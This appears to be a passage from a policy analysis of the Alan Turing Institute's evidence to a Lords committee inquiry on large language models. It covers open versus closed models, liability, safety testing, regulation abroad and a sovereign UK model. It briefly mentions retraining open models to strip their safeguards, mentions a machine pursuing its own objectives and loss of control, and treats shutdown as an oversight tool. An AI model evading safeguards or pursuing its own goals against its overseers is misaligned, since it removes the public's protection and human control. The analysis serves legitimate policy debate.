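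The contributors gave arguments for both open and closed models. Researchers can examine an open model directly, and the contributors said that most research on LLMs, including safety research, had depended on such access. Small companies can also adapt open models cheaply, including to languages other than English. But anyone can retrain an open model on harmful material to get round its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, though people had already found ways past closed models' safeguards too. The contributors therefore wanted developers to evaluate possible harms before releasing any model, open or closed.

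This even-handed view is weakest on what happens after a mistake. Ian Hogarth told the first hearing that a closed system gives a government "something closer to an off switch", while the spread of an open one can be irreversible. He said criminals had already adapted open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. Brooks replied that developers and platforms could add protections at several points. Closed models have their own dangers, including dependence on a few companies. So the Turing was right that neither type is safer in every respect, but its case for evaluation before release is stronger for open models, because it may be impossible to withdraw them afterwards.

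Its proposed remedies would also affect open and closed models unequally. A developer cannot easily monitor copies of a model running on other people's computers. If the developer were legally responsible for everything those copies produced, it might stop publishing open models, which the contributors considered "essential" to wider access.

The committee wanted a mix of open and closed models. It asked ministers to make competition an explicit aim and to avoid stifling low-risk open models. It also wanted the government's testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute, to review when it was safe to publish a model's weights. Donelan promised that any restrictions would target highly capable models.

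### Costs and the largest firms

Audits, impact assessments and registration all cost money, and the contributors warned that high compliance costs could drive small and medium-sized firms out of the market. They quoted a 2023 working paper by Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland, who noted that large AI companies were among the first to call for regulation and might want to raise barriers to entry.

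The Institute asked for heavier duties on the largest firms. This makes sense because those firms can afford the work and control the base models on which many smaller companies depend. In the bank example, only the developer knows how it trained the model.

But the contributors did not apply the answer consistently. They suggested that ministers could require bias checks and impact assessments from "companies deploying LLMs", which would include a small business with a chatbot on its website. Company size is also a poor guide to danger, since a small team can remove the safeguards from a powerful open model. The committee considered size, computing power, cost and capability as ways to decide which models should face compulsory tests. It thought capability was probably the best measure and the hardest to apply. A workable version of the Turing's idea would put the heaviest duties on developers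 of the most capable models, whatever their size, and ask much less of ordinary users.

### Liability, safety tests and the missing bill

The contributors described a "many hands" problem, in which so many companies help to build and adapt a system that nobody is clearly responsible for any harm it causes. They asked for clearer liability. Microsoft told the committee that developers could not mitigate the risks of many later uses because they would see little of them. John McDermid, a professor who gave evidence on safety-critical systems, thought the technology "far too complex to transfer liability to the user". The committee decided that developers bore some responsibility and asked for a Law Commission review to establish how much.

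Donelan's response largely accepted the Turing's account of the problem. The government's early findings were that businesses using AI could be "on the hook" for risks that began with the developer, and that existing law made it hard to hold developers to account. She said legal experts were examining the question. The Law Commission published a discussion paper on AI and the law in July 2025 but made no proposals for reform in it.

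The committee went further on safety tests than the Turing, whose contributors had asked for guidelines on evaluation before release. It wanted compulsory tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, and powers to suspend a release, recall a product or make websites take a model down. It thought relying on voluntary agreements in the long term would be naïve, partly because a company's leaders can change overnight and partly because the UK had no testing agreements with Chinese firms. It still opposed extensive legislation aimed only at LLMs, because the technology was too new.

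The government agreed that it was too early for such a law. Donelan expected binding requirements on the most capable systems eventually, and promised an update by the end of 2024. Labour won the general election in July 2024, having promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The Lords debate in November settled none of the Turing's requests. By the end of 2025, the government had not introduced an AI bill to carry out the manifesto promise.

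### Divergence from other countries

The contributors called the British plan "middle of the road", stricter than the US approach but less strict than the rules in China and the EU. They thought Britain was highly likely to diverge from the EU and warned that firms trading in both markets could pay twice to comply. They reasoned that if meeting EU rules also satisfied British ones, many exporters would follow the EU rules and gain little from British flexibility.

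This argument weakens the case for a separate British regime, but it also applies to the Turing's own list. New UK duties would add least to costs if companies could meet them with documents they already prepare for the EU. The contributors asked ministers to study the problem but did not propose this solution. The committee also expected divergence, and advised the UK to learn from other countries without copying them.

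The "middle of the road" label no longer fits well. For China, the contributors relied partly on an April 2023 news report about draft rules, although a softer final version had taken effect in August, before they submitted their evidence. In the US, they found no state legislation specifically on LLMs. California has since passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The UK had no equivalent when that law took effect in January 2026.

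The EU has delayed part of its AI Act, which became law in 2024. The duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. British exporters therefore have longer before they face some of the costs that the Institute predicted from complying with both UK and EU rules. The two legal systems still differ widely, as the Institute forecast.

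The delay also leaves in place the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. These developers must give technical information to companies that build products on their models. A British bank may benefit if its supplier has already prepared that information for European customers, but British regulators cannot use the EU's law to demand it.

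## Sovereign capability, and what the committee used

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited the Turing's written evidence 17 times in its final report, a high count for one submission. It cited the Royal Academy of Engineering, for example, 13 times. But the committee did not footnote its recommendations, so readers have to check the paragraphs before each one to see whose evidence supported it.

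The committee recommended that ministers explore a "sovereign" LLM, meaning one under British government control. The Turing's contributors had never proposed this, and the recommendation did not draw on their submission.

### The 17 citations

| Place in the report | Claim that the citation supports | Only source cited? |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 4 | LLMs make malicious activity easier and may lead to new kinds of risk | No |
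| Box 1 | Definitions of terms such as "foundation model" | No |
| Paragraph 10 | LLMs learn relationships between pieces of data and predict sequences | No |
| Paragraph 21 | Developers will connect LLMs to more tools and systems | No |
| Paragraph 22 | Some progress on bias, errors and similar weaknesses is highly likely within three years | No |
| Paragraph 113 | Risks arise in several ways, from unsuitable use to loss of control | No |
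| Paragraph 114 | LLMs will at first strengthen existing threats rather than create new ones | No |
| Paragraph 122 | LLMs allow disinformation on a new scale, and deepfakes are hard to spot | No |
| Paragraph 133 | Highly autonomous cyberattack tools do not exist yet, but sudden leaps are possible | No |
| Paragraph 159 | People disagree about who is accountable for LLMs | No |
| Paragraph 173 | The UK should not copy the US, EU or China wholesale | No |
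| Paragraph 174 | Acting early at home gives the UK more influence abroad | Yes |
| Paragraph 176 | Witnesses support a shared international approach to risk | No |
| Paragraph 177 | Witnesses support more international coordination | No |
| Paragraph 191 | Clear guidelines are needed quickly | No |
| Paragraph 203 | "Many hands" make liability hard to assign | Yes |
| Paragraph 207 | Developers' poor data labelling can cause bias later | Yes |

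The first five citations are for definitions and general trends, which the committee could have taken from many other sources. The committee did not cite the submission in its chapters on open and closed models, government strategy or copyright. The omission on open models is the most surprising, because the contributors had argued a position on them. The committee drew instead on companies such as Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and on the trade body OpenUK.

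Three of the committee's citations are to the Turing's evidence alone, and all three come shortly before a recommendation. The two about liability helped the committee describe the problem, but another witness, John McDermid, suggested the remedy it recommended, a Law Commission review.

The third is the committee's only long quotation from the submission, and it slightly changes the meaning. The contributors described the UK's approach to regulation as "middle of the road". In a separate sentence, they argued that the UK would have more influence abroad if it acted early at home. Later in the document, the Alan Turing Institute explained that acting early meant adopting the policy options it had listed, which included compulsory audits and standards for LLMs. The committee joined the two statements, which made the Turing appear to recommend delivering the middle-of-the-road approach quickly.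 In the next paragraph of its report, the committee recommended that the UK "continue to forge its own path". The contributors broadly supported the government's approach, but they wanted the UK to add to it.

Several of the shared citations also come before recommendations. For example, the one on clear guidelines precedes a call for the central function to publish guidance across sectors. Three other sources made the same point, so the committee could have reached its conclusion without the Turing's evidence.

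### Why the count is weak evidence of influence

A footnote identifies a source that agrees with a sentence, but readers can't tell from it whether the source changed anyone's mind or whether the committee's staff added it after the members had decided. Some footnotes are also imprecise. The one in paragraph 113 is attached to a description of a machine pursuing its own objectives, which the contributors never discussed in detail, so the note probably covers the whole list of risks above it.

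The count also leaves out the Turing's other contributions to the inquiry. The passage on the central function cites Florian Ostmann's oral evidence, and the one on disinformation cites Jean Innes's. The committee took a diagram of LLM capabilities from a paper on intelligence analysis by CETaS, the institute's security centre. It cited the same paper in its discussion of sovereign capability, as evidence that LLMs could be useful to the public sector. The institute's Michael Wooldridge also advised the committee, within agreed limits.

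The submission may also have influenced the committee where it wasn't cited. The contributors wrote that voluntary mechanisms were "insufficient on their own", and the committee came to a similar view about safety agreements with AI companies without citing the submission. The committee may have taken the point from the Turing, from someone else or from its own discussions. The clearest sign of limited influence is that the committee didn't adopt shared sandboxes or a statutory footing for the White Paper's principles, two of the contributors' three main requests, although it cited the submission on other matters.

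### Market power and national dependence

The contributors worried that a few companies, mostly in the US and to a lesser degree China, controlled the technology. Quoting the US Federal Trade Commission, they described two ways such firms could shut out competitors. A firm can bundle several products into one package, or tie them by selling one only to customers who also buy another. A company that offers only an AI application would struggle against either tactic.

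The contributors mainly proposed regulatory answers. They supported stricter rules for the largest firms and the Competition and Markets Authority's review of foundation models. They also favoured open collaborations between government, universities, industry and charities, which could find "alternative pathways" to advanced models for research or the public good. This was the closest they came to proposing a publicly backed model, and they named no budget, owner or host for one. They expected the collaborations to draw on talent from around the world, and these could produce a model that nobody in Britain controlled.

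Market concentration and national dependence are separate problems. If ten American companies competed fiercely to supply British hospitals, prices might fall, but the hospitals would still depend on American suppliers and, ultimately, on American law. A single British supplier would reduce that dependence but could still overcharge. The contributors addressed market concentration, but touched on national dependence only when they discussed hardware. They noted that Nvidia's A100 chips, widely used in AI, were already hard to obtain in Europe, and that US controls might make advanced chips even scarcer. They treated this as a limit on technical progress and drew no conclusion about British policy.

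Innes came close to discussing sovereign capability at the first hearing, when Baroness Healy of Primrose Hill asked her about the government's taskforce. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, she pointed to industrial labs' budgets, "not just for talent but for compute", and said that government would have to make "a step change" in response. She supported the taskforce's ambition but did not suggest that the UK should build a model.

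### Who raised sovereignty

When the government funded the taskforce in April 2023, before the inquiry began, it said the money would help to "ensure sovereign capabilities" and encourage the use of safe models. Outside advisers were making similar arguments. In February 2023 Sir Tony Blair and Lord Hague of Richmond had called for a domestic capability that could support public services and make the state less reliant on foreign suppliers. The AI Council, an expert group that advised the government until ministers disbanded it that summer, had proposed a "proving ground" where researchers and practitioners could apply AI models to national problems.

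By the time the Turing submitted its evidence in September, the taskforce was focusing on safety. At the first hearing, Hogarth described its core objective as "state capacity", by which he meant enough experts in government to test companies' models independently. A government can do that without owning a model. In November the work on public-sector AI and British capabilities passed to officials in the technology department.

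The contributors could therefore easily have known about the idea. The simplest explanation for their silence is that the committee had not asked about it.

At the same hearing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI made a commercial case for organisations having their own models. He said most uses of LLMs would need only small models, which an organisation could build in-house and customise without giving its data to "a company on the other side of the planet". He also told members the government of Abu Dhabi had funded an open model, released the week before, that rivalled one of the models behind ChatGPT.

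### The committee's three options

The committee thought LLMs could reduce paperwork in public services and help with education, healthcare and research. It considered three ways for the government to acquire its own LLMs.

The first option was to buy a commercial model off the shelf. This would be quick and cheap, but the government would depend on the supplier and have little control over safety, bias or data privacy. The second was to develop a model from scratch, which would give the government the most control but require expensive research of a kind that it does badly.

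The committee preferred the third option, in which an outside developer would build the model to the government's ethical and safety standards. The government would run it under licence on its own secure systems, and departments could adapt smaller versions to their own work. The government could also use the model to try out new safety features. Dame Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow had told members that the UK had "fabulous resources" in health, statistical, geographic and environmental data.

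Epoch, a research group, estimated that building and maintaining the infrastructure for an LLM would cost $300 million to $600 million. Renting enough computing power to train one might cost $40 million to $100 million. The committee stressed value for money and ruled out high-stakes uses, such as in the legal system, for now. It recommended only that the government explore "the options for and feasibility of" a sovereign capability.

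This reasoning has two weaknesses. The first is that the committee left out a fourth option, downloading an open model and running it on government computers. Brooks had said that his company adapted Meta's Llama 2 within days of its release. An open model would keep sensitive data inside government, and the supplier could not switch it off. Officials would have no say in how the developer had trained it, so the committee's concerns about bias and oversight would remain, but the government could have weighed that drawback against the cost of commissioning something new.

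The other weakness is that models go out of date quickly. Epoch also expected the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model to reach between $600 million and $3 billion within three years. A model commissioned for a fraction of that would soon fall behind those civil servants could use at home, and the government would have to keep paying for replacements. The preferred option would also leave some dependence, because the committee did not require the developer to be British, and whoever built the model would still hold much of the expertise needed to update it.

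A sovereign model makes most sense for work that involves secrets or very sensitive records, where control matters more than the latest capabilities. For drafting letters or summarising consultations, using several suppliers, with contracts that let departments switch between them, would be easier to justify.

Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the committee that he could see the advantages "in principle". He wanted to "wait for the evidence", including advice on the next generation of models that he expected in early 2024.

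### Computing power and the Sovereign AI Unit

The committee also wanted more public computing power, with fair access for researchers and small companies. The Conservative government had announced £900 million for a supercomputer and a national AI research facility in March 2023, and another £500 million that November. Microsoft alone was planning to spend £2.5 billion on British data centres over three years.

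In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of these public investment plans, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, and said that its predecessor had never set aside the money. In January 2025 it accepted a plan by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. That June it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. In July, Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, opened fully at a university in Bristol. It gave British researchers a machine in their own country, but they still rely on an American company for the chips.

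Clifford's plan also led to a Sovereign AI Unit, to which ministers allocated up to £500 million in 2025 to strengthen British AI companies and research. One of its early projects, OpenBind, produces data for drug discovery. This aim reflects a broader idea of sovereignty than the committee's, because a successful British AI company may bring the country income and bargaining power without giving a government department a model it controls.

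Meanwhile, the government kept using commercial models. Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants that ministers announced in January 2025, relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Using several suppliers makes it easier to replace any one of them, but all three are American. In practice, this was close to the off-the-shelf option that the committee considered too risky.

### The Turing's change of direction

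Sovereignty became a pressing matter for the Turing in July 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to its chair, Doug Gurr, asking the institute to make defence and national security the core of its work. He suggested that it needed leaders with relevant experience and warned that the government could review its long-term funding. The institute was in a poor position to refuse because it had secured £100 million over five years in 2024.

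In its 2023 submission, the Turing hoped to apply LLMs to defence and security, alongside health, the environment, and digital society and policy. Kyle was now asking for a clear order of priority. The institute was already reorganising and closing projects, including some on online harms, housing and health inequality, and many of its staff had lost confidence in its leadership. Innes announced in September 2025 that she would step down.

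The Turing did take a position on sovereign capability in July 2025, when it said in a public response to Kyle's letter that it was focusing on work that supported the UK's sovereign AI capabilities, including in defence and national security. Its main funder had just demanded much the same thing, so the statement is weak evidence of what its researchers thought. It was also too general to answer the committee's question, because an institute can support sovereign capability without believing that the government should commission its own LLM.
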